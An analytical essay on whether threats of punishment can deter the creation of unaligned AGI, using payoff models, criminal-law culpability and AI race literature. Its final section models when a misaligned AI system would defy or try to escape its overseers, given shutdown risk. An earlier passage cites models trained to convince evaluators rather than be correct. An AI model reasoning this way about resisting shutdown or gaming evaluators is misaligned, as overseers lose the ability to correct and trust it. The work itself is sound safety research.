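# Why deterrence constrains deliberate but not accidental creation of unaligned AGI

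## Unaligned AGI, deterrence and the difference between intent and accident

Threats of punishment can deter people from deliberately creating a dangerous artificial intelligence. They do far less to deter people who would create one by mistake, because those people do not expect the disaster that would get them punished. The system itself may also have no reason to heed a threat.

Artificial general intelligences (AGIs) are AI systems able to do most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. An AGI is unaligned, or misaligned, when it pursues goals that its builder (the company, state or group that develops it) did not intend. The outcome people fear most from an unaligned AGI is loss of control, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines as AI systems operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control".

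Misalignment usually arises without anybody choosing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways this can happen. A developer may reward a poor stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, without making them correct more often. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, and when they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot.

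Deliberate cases are stranger, but possible. Someone might instruct an AI system to undermine human control out of malice or because they believe humans should have less of it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that some players may want to deploy an unaligned superintelligence, an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An AGI that attacks people on its builder's orders does what its builder intended, so it may well be "developer-aligned" in the terms of *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026). The phrase "deliberate creation of unaligned AGI" better fits a builder who releases a system knowing that nobody controls its goals. A threat affects both builders in much the same way because both choose the catastrophe.

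### The argument from proliferation

Even if the first AGI turned out to be safe, other builders would follow, and one laboratory's success would not prevent another from using worse methods or taking less care. Suppose, for illustration, that each builder has a 5% chance of producing an unaligned AGI and that these chances are independent. With *n* builders, the chance of at least one unaligned AGI is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or 40% for ten builders, 64% for twenty and 92% for fifty. Real builders are not independent, since those who copy a design also copy its safety or its flaws. But if newcomers keep arriving and the risk each one adds does not shrink toward zero, one of them will eventually produce an unaligned AGI.

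Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, gave a bleak version of the argument in a September 2021 group chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He said that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not stop somebody else from building AGI and killing everyone "3 months or 2 years later". In his scenario, DeepMind builds AGI first and another laboratory follows within a year. A couple of years later, the technology reaches less careful companies, hobbyists, and intelligence agencies stealing code from one another. The early systems are safe only while their owners refrain from giving them more computing power, and although the first three owners may hold back, the fourth does not.

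Yudkowsky's argument is almost entirely about accidents. The builders he describes go ahead because they think AGI would be exciting or profitable, and "they don't expect it to destroy the world". Another participant had just suggested that nobody wants an unaligned AGI, except possibly "omnicidal maniacs".

Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, reaches a similar fear from the opposite assumption, that builders do learn to make AGIs that follow their owners' orders. AGIs capable of improving themselves then spread to more and more owners, who face a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players. Everyone would do better if everyone held back, but the first owner to tell an AGI to hide, improve itself and attack probably wins. Herd expects the most ruthless owner to move first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. The nearest precedent is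 the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far, though with only nine participants.

The same argument leads to two different disasters. In Herd's scenario, an attacker is deciding whether to attack and could, in principle, take a penalty into account, although one who expects to win outright may expect nobody to be left to impose it. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the builder isn't considering an attack, so a penalty for attacking would not deter them.

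The best current evidence on how quickly later builders follow concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The research group Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the most capable of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests of ability. An October 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute put the cyber lag at four to seven months, and noted that users can strip the guardrails from such models. These figures are at the short end of Yudkowsky's range, but they describe today's models, and a laboratory that kept its AGI secret might hold its lead for longer.

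The weaker premise of the argument from proliferation is that one failure is enough for catastrophe. Proliferation would be survivable if earlier, safe AGIs could contain a later, dangerous one. Herd doubts they could, arguing that stopping explosions is harder than setting them off by surprise. One commenter on the post hoped for a world in which defence has the advantage and many actors hold AGI in a balance of power. Nobody has settled whether such containment would work, and the argument depends on the answer.

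### Stopping later builders or restraining them

One response is a pivotal act, a decisive step, usually taken with an aligned AI, that stops others from building unaligned AGI. The standard example is an AGI that destroys the world's advanced computer chips. Herd thinks an early AGI would have to use cruder means, such as hacking rival projects' software to sabotage them and then monitoring the world for new ones. Herd also thinks an attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

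Yudkowsky himself, quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, says that an AGI weak enough to be safe is too weak to prevent other AGIs, while if it is strong enough to prevent them, its weakness no longer makes it safe. A commenter on Herd's post raised political objections, pointing out that a pivotal act is illegal, that no laboratory shows any sign of planning one, and that the United States did not block the Soviet atomic project when it could have. *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* also argues that planning such an act damages the institutions that adopt the plan. The follow-up essay recommends many smaller acts by many people and institutions, which are harder to coordinate but involve less extreme risks.

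An agreement is a gentler way to stop later builders. Herd hopes the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI will be frightened enough to declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development. They would offer other governments a share of the benefits and use their AGI to enforce the ban.

Enforcing any moratorium relies on the other response, deterrence, which leaves later builders able to proceed but threatens them with consequences if they do. Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal for an international ban called for signatories to be prepared to bomb a data centre that violated it. States can also make such threats without a moratorium, as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states deter each other's bids for superintelligence by threatening to sabotage them.

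### What a deterrent threat needs

*Understanding Deterrence* (Mazarr, 2021) defines deterrence as discouraging or restraining someone from taking unwanted actions, and distinguishes two kinds. Deterrence by denial makes the act look likely to fail, as when a state stations enough troops on a border to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment threatens the actor with a penalty even if the act succeeds, such as sanctions after a successful invasion. For AGI, sabotage that would keep a project from finishing is denial, and a prison sentence for the director of a finished project is punishment.

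Mazarr reports that most classic studies find deterrence by denial more reliable than deterrence by punishment, partly because an aggressor can doubt that the other side will carry out a punishment. Both depend on the odds and costs the would-be aggressor perceives, rather than the true ones. In 1941 Japan's leaders persuaded themselves that they could win a war against the United States, and American strength did not deter them.

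David Abecassis drew on Mazarr's work for a checklist of seven conditions in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Abecassis wrote it for rivalry between governments, but it applies to any builder:

1. The unwanted act requires crossing the red line, which is the stated act or capability that triggers the response. A builder should have no permitted route to the same result.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line. Somebody outside the project has to be able to tell when the builder has crossed it.
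3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly, so that the builder knows which activities would provoke a response.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible: the builder believes that the other side has the means to carry out the threat.
5. The deterrer's will is credible. The builder also believes that the other side would act despite the price it would pay itself.
6. The threatened cost exceeds the net gain that the builder expects from the act.
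7. The builder responds to costs and benefits. Perfect rationality is unnecessary, but consequences have to enter into the decision.

Abecassis illustrates the framework with American efforts to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. A government would know it was launching an invasion of that size, which may be why the checklist has no separate condition that the deterred party *know* it is committing the unwanted act. For AGI, that condition needs to be stated, because a builder can fully satisfy the seventh condition, weighing every consequence it foresees, and still cause a catastrophe it did not foresee. This problem is smaller if the red line marks something the builder can recognise at the time, such as skipping a required safety test, and larger if the line is the catastrophe itself.

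### From purpose to blameless accident

"By mistake" covers a wide range of states of mind, which criminal lawyers have classified. Section 2.02 of the *Model Penal Code*, the American Law Institute's template for US state legislatures, defines four kinds of culpability. An accident is blameless when none of the four applies.

| State of mind | Test | Example with AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | A sect builds an AGI in order to end human life |
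| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A government losing a war releases a system that its own scientists say will almost surely escape control and kill millions |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A safety team puts the chance of losing control at one in ten, and the director launches anyway to beat a rival |
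| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but is not | A start-up enlarges a copied model without running the usual tests for deception, and the danger never occurs to its founders |
| Blameless accident | None of the above | A laboratory follows the best known practice, outside reviewers agree, and the system has a flaw that no existing test could reveal |

Recklessness, unlike negligence, requires awareness of the risk. The reckless director goes ahead despite seeing the risk, which the negligent founders never do. For both, the Code also requires a gross deviation from the conduct or care that the situation demanded, so an ordinary mistake is neither reckless nor negligent.

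Sincere optimism lowers a builder's level of culpability under the Model Penal Code. The Code treats a person as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, "unless he actually believes that it does not exist". A director who thinks a system very probably has hidden goals therefore counts as knowing that it has them, while a director who sees the same test results and honestly believes the system is sound does not. Mistake is a defence whenever it negates the state of mind that the offence requires. Where a criminal statute doesn't specify the state of mind for an element of an offence, the Code requires at least recklessness, which involves awareness of the risk. Negligence is enough only if the legislature has provided for it, so by default a builder who is unaware of the risk is not criminally guilty.

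*Why I hate the “accident vs. misuse” AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, argues against sorting AI catastrophes into accidents and misuse. It grants that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but says most people are somewhat selfish and will trade some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Calling the result an accident, it argues, makes it sound unforeseeable and excuses the developers. Several commenters defended the word, pointing out that people blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes and still call them accidents. They argued that the useful question is whether the people who switched on the AGI wanted what it did. By that test, somebody who sets out to become a dictator and loses control of the AGI has also had an accident.

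The commenters are more convincing about what "accident" means, but the post's author is more convincing about what happens in practice. A catastrophe can reasonably be called accidental when its builder neither aimed at it nor saw it as practically certain. But this definition includes a great deal of recklessness, and a reckless builder is aware of the danger, so a threat can still influence the decision. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists competitive pressure among the reasons a developer might be less cautious. Such pressure leads some people to cut corners knowingly and others to stop looking for danger.

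### Who receives the threat

A threat meant to prevent an AGI catastrophe can have three targets. The first is a builder who wants the catastrophe or accepts it as a side effect of pursuing another goal, which corresponds to purpose and knowledge in the Code. The second is a builder who causes the catastrophe by mistake, through anything from recklessness to blameless accident. The third is the AI system.

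The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) classifies risks for engineering purposes, partly by who, if anyone, has bad intent. In misuse, it is the user. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's wishes, and the paper treats the system as the adversary. In mistakes, the system causes harm without realising it, and there is no adversary. The fourth category, structural risk, covers harms that arise from the interaction of many parties and that no change in one person's behaviour or one system's design would have prevented.

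This classification leaves out the developer's state of mind, which matters little to engineers choosing safeguards but is essential to anyone making threats. The same misaligned system, doing the same damage, could come from a sect, a reckless director or a conscientious laboratory with bad luck, and a threat that stops the sect might make no difference to the laboratory. Structural risk is also hard to deter, because if a race among many builders erodes everyone's caution, a threat against any one of them does not end the race.

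Threatening the AI system is different from threatening its builder. For a threat against the system to work, the system would have to recognise it, believe it, and stand to lose something it values. A threat against the builder has to work before the system is released, because a builder who has lost control of the system can no longer recall it to avoid the penalty. After that, threats could only work by influencing the system itself.

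## Why a threat of punishment moves deliberate builders more than careless ones

In a simple model of the decision to switch on an AGI, the effect of a threat of punishment depends on the builder's own estimate of the risk.

### The builder's calculation

Suppose that a builder gains *G* if its AGI works as intended and loses *L* if the AGI causes a catastrophe, because the builder suffers along with everyone else. The builder's own estimate of the chance of catastrophe is *p*. A government has announced a penalty *F* that follows a catastrophe and applies in no other case, and *s* is the chance that a punisher survives to impose it. A builder that compares expected gains with expected losses goes ahead if

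(1 − *p*)*G* > *p*(*L* + *sF*)

The left side is the expected gain from success. On the right, *pL* is the expected loss from the catastrophe itself, and the threat adds only *p* × *s* × *F*.

Let *L* and *F* both be 1,000 and let *s* be 1, meaning the catastrophe is survivable and punishment is certain to follow. A careless builder expects to gain 100 from success and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Without the threat, its expected payoff is 99 − 10, or 89. The threat subtracts another 10, leaving 79, so the builder still builds. To stop it, the government would have to threaten a fine of more than 8,900, which is 89 times what the builder hopes to gain. Few firms could pay a fine that large.

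A state that knows it is gambling is reckless in the Model Penal Code's terms. Suppose such a state expects to gain 1,500 from success and puts the chance of catastrophe at 50%, so its expected payoff without the threat is 750 − 500, or 250. The same threat now lowers that payoff by 500, to −250, and the state stops. For a builder who is practically certain of a catastrophe, *p* is close to 1, so doubt about whether the disaster will happen barely weakens the threat.

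| Builder | Gain from success | Believed risk | Payoff without threat | Payoff with threat of 1,000 | Penalty needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless builder | 100 | 1% | 89 | 79 | Above 8,900 |
| Same builder with an accurate estimate | 100 | 20% | −120 | −320 | None |
| State gambling knowingly | 1,500 | 50% | 250 | −250 | Above 500 |

The middle row covers the case where the careless builder was wrong and the true risk was 20%. If the builder had believed this, its expected payoff would have been 80 − 200 = −120, and it would have stopped without any threat. Correcting the estimate lowers the expected payoff by 209, while threatening the builder lowers it by 10.

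Rearranging the formula shows that the highest risk a builder will accept is *G* / (*G* + *L* + *sF*). For a builder with 100 to gain, the threat lowers this limit from 9.1% to 4.8%, so it changes the decision only if the builder's estimate of the risk lies between those figures. A builder with a higher estimate would have stopped anyway, and one with a lower estimate carries on. For a state with 1,500 to gain, the limit falls from 60% to 43%, so the threat changes the decision over a much wider range of estimates.

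A threat can still influence a careless builder indirectly, by making it worthwhile to check the design. Perhaps the builder's 1% risk is an average of a 95% chance that the design carries no risk and a 5% chance that it has a flaw that raises the risk to 20%. A reliable test would let the builder cancel if the design is flawed. Without the threat, cancelling avoids an expected loss of 120 in one case out of twenty, so the test is worth 6. With the threat, cancelling avoids an expected loss of 320, so the test is worth 16. If the test costs 10, the builder runs it only because of the threat. But a builder who never considers that the flaw might exist will see no value in the test, however large the penalty, which is one reason to penalise skipping the test itself.

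The model also assumes that people give a 1% chance of prison one hundredth the weight of a certain sentence. A nervous director might give it more weight, which would make them easier to deter than the formula implies, while an overconfident one might ignore it and be harder to deter. Overconfident people are probably more common among builders who cause catastrophes by mistake.

### When nobody is left to punish

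*s* is the share of possible catastrophes that would leave a punisher in place, and so far it has been 1. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, *s* is zero and the threat deters neither deliberate nor careless builders. The gambling state's expected payoff returns to 250, so it builds. With a penalty of 1,000, the state breaks even when *s* is one half. If it believes *s* is lower than that, the threat no longer stops it.

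Under nuclear deterrence, as Goldstein and Salib (2025) describe it in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, a superpower that attacked the other could expect the defender to destroy it in a second strike. This was possible because the defender's weapons would survive the attack. By contrast, an AGI that exterminated humanity would leave no one to punish its builder, who would be dead anyway.

David Tan, a finance researcher who has modelled the race to AGI, concedes in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that nobody can enforce liability after an existential disaster. He thinks the threat still has some force because a builder cannot tell beforehand whether a misaligned system would cause that disaster or a smaller one. Both would come from the same failure, so the precautions a builder takes to avoid paying for the smaller one also make the larger one less likely.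 This is a good argument about builders who expect most failures to be survivable, but it doesn't apply to a builder convinced that its AGI will either work or kill everyone, and builders of the most capable systems are the most likely to think so.

Punishment also fails to deter people who are indifferent to their own death, but for a different reason. In the model, the builder loses something in the catastrophe and would lose more from the punishment. A sect that builds an AGI to end human life wants the catastrophe, and if it succeeds, nobody will be left to punish it. The leaders of a government losing a war may expect execution whatever they do, so neither the disaster nor the penalty adds much to what they already face. Deterrence by denial can still work on such people, because they want the plan to succeed. Punishment deters deliberate builders who want to live and enjoy what they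 gain.

### The most optimistic builder goes first

When there are many possible builders, the lowest estimate of the risk matters more than the average, because whoever holds it is the most likely to go ahead. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one member of a group can take a step that affects everybody. Each member estimates the value of the step with some random error. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest tends to be too high, and it determines whether anyone takes the step.

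In one example, the step is harmful, with a true value of −1, and the errors in agents' estimates of that value follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent mistakes the step for a good one about 16% of the time. With four agents, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. By the same calculation, the chance is 82% with ten agents and 97% with twenty.

The curse arises even though every agent in the model wants only the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell nobody. Other scientists could have made the same discovery and may have kept quiet too. When war broke out, Rotblat decided that the danger of a German bomb justified telling colleagues, which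 set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether speaking was a mistake. They are less forgiving of Thomas Austin, the landowner who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 because he believed they could do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, and only one of them had to misjudge the harm for the rabbits to be introduced.

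The curse weakens a threat triggered by catastrophe, because the builders most likely to go ahead are those who give the threat the least weight. Suppose the builders with 100 to gain face a true risk of 20%. One in ten still estimates it below 9.1% and would build without a threat, while one in twenty estimates it below 4.8% and would build despite a threat of 1,000. The threat halves the number of willing builders. But if twenty builders err independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead falls only from 88% to 64%, and with fifty builders it falls from 99.5% to 92%.

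Good intentions may weaken deterrence further. A builder convinced that its AGI will cure diseases for everyone counts that benefit in *G*, and a personal penalty looks small by comparison.

The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that the unilateralist's curse afflicts only people who act naively on their own impressions. A more careful person would reason that their choice matters only if nobody else is willing to act, in which case everybody else has judged the step harmful and is probably right. But if everyone always held back for this reason, their restraint would reveal nothing about what they think. So in equilibrium each person with a favourable impression acts only some of the time. With fifteen people whose impressions are 75% accurate, each should act on a favourable impression about 15% of the time. The chance that somebody takes a harmful step is then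 about 43%, compared with 99% if all fifteen trust their own impressions.

That is a large improvement, though 43% is still high when the outcome is a catastrophe. The post also cites research that found firms bidding with impressive rationality in federal auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated the value of what is for sale. But a firm that overpays at one auction can bid lower at the next, while a builder that has caused a catastrophe may not get another chance. An AGI builder can also explain away its rivals' restraint by telling itself that they lack the chips, money or talent, and that their hesitation is no evidence about the danger.

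Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position should defer to laws and institutions. They add that where no international law exists, national laws only shift the problem to the choice between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of the step is the most likely to permit it. Penalties have the same weakness if each country punishes only the builders within its borders, because the most optimistic builder will look for a country whose government shares that optimism.

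### How rivalry erodes care

Builders also watch each other, and fear of losing can make them accept risks they would otherwise refuse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this, in which several teams race to build the first AI. Chance sets each team's capability, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster.

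A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Cutting safety a little improves a team's chance of winning but makes its victory more dangerous, and the teams settle where these two effects balance. If no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, the probability of disaster is

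1 − *μ*/(*en*)

where *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the top of the range of capabilities. (If *μ* is larger than *en*, the teams take no risks at all.) A high *μ* means that skill decides the race and that skimping on safety gains little. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity brings these down to zero and 60%.

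In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, more teams therefore mean more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Similarly, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed.

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider penalties, but suppose the winner must pay one equal to the value of the prize if its AI causes a disaster, and that somebody survives to collect it. Five teams with *μ* and *e* equal to 1 then choose a safety level of 0.7 instead of 0.2, and the probability of disaster drops from 80% to 30%. The penalty works this well because the teams are reckless as a result of competition, and each knows exactly how much risk it is running.

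*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put human participants in a simplified race and found that their choices depended on what their opponent had just done and on who was ahead. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The paper concludes that competition changes the strategic value of taking a risk, so safety can fail even among people who do not underestimate the danger. A penalty could influence builders who recognise the danger, but it would have less effect on those who stop looking for it under the same pressure. The experiment cannot show how common this second group is, because it only gave participants a simple choice between safe and unsafe development.

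The builder's own share of the disaster is a deterrent that needs no government, but rivalry weakens it too. In Tan's model, two players race to deploy an AGI, and the loser gets nothing. With the same letters as before, and *I* for the cost of the project, the player who deploys first expects (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* − *I*. The player who holds back expects −*pL*, because the rival's AGI can destroy it as thoroughly as its own can. Since *pL* appears in both payoffs, it cancels out, and each player prefers to go first whenever (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *I*, however large the catastrophe.

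With a 50% risk, a project cost of 10 and a loss of 1,000, deploying is worthwhile on its own merits only if the prize exceeds 1,020, but each player will race for any prize above 20. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential loss grows. A January 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the argument to the United States and China, whose governments might know that the technology is unsafe but fear a rival's victory more.

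A penalty does not cancel in this way, because it falls only on the builder responsible, but it has to be larger than before. The gambling state in the earlier example stopped when it faced a penalty of 1,000, because its alternative was a payoff of zero. If it is sure that a rival will otherwise deploy an equally risky system, holding back has an expected payoff of −500 and building under the same threat has one of −250, so it builds. Only a penalty above 1,500 would stop it. But if the rival faces the same threat, each state would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same. A threat of 1,000 can then sustain mutual restraint, though it is too small to create it where neither side trusts the other.

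Tan adds that a builder who thinks its own methods are safer than its rival's has another incentive to deploy first, equal to the loss from a catastrophe (*L*) times the difference between the two risks. If the builder puts its own risk at 10% and the rival's at 20%, a loss of 1,000 adds 100 to the incentive. A larger loss therefore makes deploying first seem more urgent. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though at most one of these companies can be right to think itself the safest.

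### Does mutual assured destruction have a counterpart?

Some researchers think builders will be careful without any threat, since a catastrophe would kill them too. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's paper on AGI safety, made this argument in August 2019 as a doctoral student. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, he very roughly guessed a 90% chance that AI would not work against humanity and drive it extinct, even without extra effort from people especially concerned about the long-term future. He thought so partly because extinction would be as bad for the institutions developing AI as for everyone else.

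An interviewer asked Shah whether competition would push people to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah doubted it, and rejected a common comparison with mutual assured destruction, in which each Cold War superpower refrained from a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Nuclear deterrence requires a threat to hurt the other side, he said, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI also hits whoever caused it. He expected the prospect of extinction to make the United States and China take significantly less risk, even if they believed that the first to build AGI would win everything.

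A reader found this puzzling and argued in a forum exchange that mutual assured destruction relies on the threat of a disaster that destroys both sides. In the reader's view, an AI laboratory would avoid releasing a misaligned superintelligence for the same reason that the United States avoided attacking Russia. If the two cases are alike, the record of nuclear brinkmanship is a bad sign, because governments ran terrible risks under that system.

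Shah replied that he had put the point badly and meant that *deploying* a dangerous AI harms the deployer, whereas deploying a nuclear weapon does not in itself harm the country that has it. Mutual assured destruction arises, he suggested, when a technology lets one side destroy the other and remain unharmed, but destroys both if both use it. The one-sided advantage starts the race, and an unaligned AI offers no such advantage because everyone loses if anyone deploys it, so nobody would build AI if all it did was endanger the world.

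The reader partly agreed, accepting that the nuclear arms race is weak evidence that a race to build unsafe AI will begin, because the first country with the bomb could use it safely, unlike the first builder of an unaligned AGI. But the reader added that the comparison might become relevant again if an AI race began for some other reason. Shah agreed with that summary.

Each of them was partly right, as the payoff model helps to show. Under mutual assured destruction, the attacker fears *F*, a punishment that the victim chooses to inflict, and has to judge whether the victim will go through with it. The builder of an unaligned AGI fears *L*, which happens without anyone deciding to inflict it. *L* does not depend on a credible threat or a surviving punisher, so in those respects it is a better deterrent than a nuclear arsenal. But the builder multiplies both *L* and the penalty by *p*. Unless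 it is acting deliberately, the builder does not know that its AGI is unaligned. The system may be aligned, and with probability 1 − *p* it brings the one-sided advantage that Shah identified as the cause of races, so a builder who thinks *p* is tiny expects a large gain with little danger.

In another discussion from the same period, one participant compared the race to an auction in which rivals keep bidding higher levels of risk. Another replied that the bidding should stop well before the end, because almost any team would prefer a rival's success to near-certain disaster. If one team is running a 99% risk of disaster and its rival a 98% risk, the first could promise not to build, which would let the rival slow down and proceed at 1%. The first participant agreed that a team could back down, but said each would want the other to do so first, as in a game of chicken. The second participant's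 argument also assumes that both teams know their risks are that high.

Formal work now supports the optimistic view better than it did in 2019. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Neither firm faces a penalty or cares about anyone else. If the risk is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria. At high risk, the fear of losing their own profits is enough to make mutual restraint the only equilibrium.

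This seems to contradict Tan, in whose model the size of the disaster makes no difference. There, a firm gains nothing by holding back because its rival deploys anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can adjust their speed at any time, and a firm that pauses can count on fear of disaster to hold its rival back too. Which assumption is closer to the truth may depend on how well rivals can see each other. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about openness, finding that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. But their teams choose once and cannot react to each other, which is less realistic for a contest that lasts for years.

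There are some signs of mutual restraint. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up, and Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Voicing support is easy, but these are the builders who race regardless in the pessimistic models.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the argument from self-interest to states. According to the paper, advocates of racing picture a prisoner's dilemma in which a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. With those payoffs, a country should race whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for both racing from 2 to 1, because racing makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff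 for racing alone from 4 to 3, because being first may not bring lasting dominance. A country then gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. It still does better by racing if its rival is certain to race, but they doubt that any rival is certain to, and they suggest that extinction may be worse than letting the rival win.

All these arguments from self-interest depend on the builder recognizing the danger. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know how the risk grows as they outrun safety research. If two real firms believed the risk was low, they would race like the firms in the low-risk case, whatever the true risk. Likewise, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised numbers will restrain only a government that accepts them. In the first worked example, the builder believed the risk was 1%, so its own potential loss of 1,000 reduced its payoff by only 10. Had it used the true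 figure of 20%, the same loss would have reduced its payoff by 200.

Shah answered that builders will see the danger because AI will improve gradually. He expected systems to fail in minor ways before they could fail in ways that caused extinction, and he expected researchers to fix the underlying problems instead of patching the symptoms. He acknowledged that much depended on gradual improvement, and would put the chance of doom at perhaps 70% if AI went from below human level to vastly above it within a week. His interviewer suggested that researchers might misread the early failures and deploy a larger system that was deceiving them. Shah had no decisive argument against this, but thought it would be strange if nobody noticed and investigated an AI system deliberately hiding information.

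Tan is more pessimistic about such warnings, arguing that a smaller disaster leaves the prize for winning intact. That is reasonable for racers who already know the risk and have decided to run it. A careless builder has not made that decision, and a warning can change its estimate of the risk. Even a warning too weak to stop it may make a threat effective. Suppose a minor accident elsewhere persuades the careless builder to raise its estimate from 1% to 6%. Its expected payoff without a threat is then 34, so it would still build. With the penalty of 1,000, the payoff is −26, so it stops.

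## Whether a misaligned AI system can itself be deterred

Once a builder has lost control of a misaligned system, any further threat has to work on the system itself.

### What a threat to an AI system needs

A threat can change what an AI system does only if four conditions hold:

- The system values something that humans can take away, such as its computing power, its continued operation or progress towards its goal.
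- It foresees the penalty when it chooses what to do.
- It believes that humans are able and willing to impose the penalty.
- It expects good behaviour to avert the penalty.

The last condition is easy to overlook because states that threaten each other seldom plan to attack regardless of what the other does. But when a better AI system is ready, developers routinely retire the old one even if it has done nothing wrong.

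A small model shows how the conditions interact. Suppose a system expects to achieve *W* if it breaks free of human control and *K* if it goes on doing as it is told. If it tries to break free, humans stop it with probability *c*. If it behaves, they shut it down anyway with probability *r*. Being shut down is worth nothing to it. The system complies if

(1 − *r*)*K* > (1 − *c*)*W*

Suppose *W* is 100 and *K* is 20, so an obedient system achieves a fifth of what a free one would. If the system is sure that humans will leave it running as long as it behaves, it complies whenever their chance of stopping it is above 80%. If it thinks they are 50% likely to shut it down regardless, it complies only when that chance is above 90%.

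| System | Chance that humans can stop it | Payoff from defying | Payoff from complying | Payoff from complying if shutdown is 80% likely anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than its overseers | 95% | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| Roughly equal to them | 50% | 50 | 20 | 4 |
| Impossible to stop | 0% | 100 | 20 | 4 |

The weaker system complies as long as it trusts its overseers not to shut it down. If it thinks shutdown is 80% likely whatever it does, it defies them because it would lose little by doing so. The roughly equal system defies them in both cases, because a 50% chance of gaining 100 by defying is better than a guaranteed 20 from obeying. It would comply if obedience were worth more than 50. Humans have no penalty to impose on a system that nobody can stop.

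The model assumes that the system foresees the penalty, but the weakest systems may not. The ability to understand a threat and the ability to resist it probably grow together, because both depend on planning and knowledge of how people behave. Threats therefore work best on systems of intermediate ability, which can take a threat seriously but cannot defeat whoever makes it. Nobody knows how wide that range is or how quickly an improving system would pass through it.

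A misaligned AI system may doubt whether its overseers are willing to shut it down, as well as whether they are able to. A company that earns most of its revenue from one system would lose that revenue by switching it off, and the system might know this. Such doubts matter more the stronger the system is, because its overseers' chance of success is already low.

### What humans could take away

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, doubts that a misaligned system has much to lose. Gunitsky argues that nuclear deterrence works because modern weapons can reach everything inside a country's borders, so every country has in effect put itself up as collateral. A misaligned AI has no territory, population, cities or industry to put up, and no domestic public to answer to.

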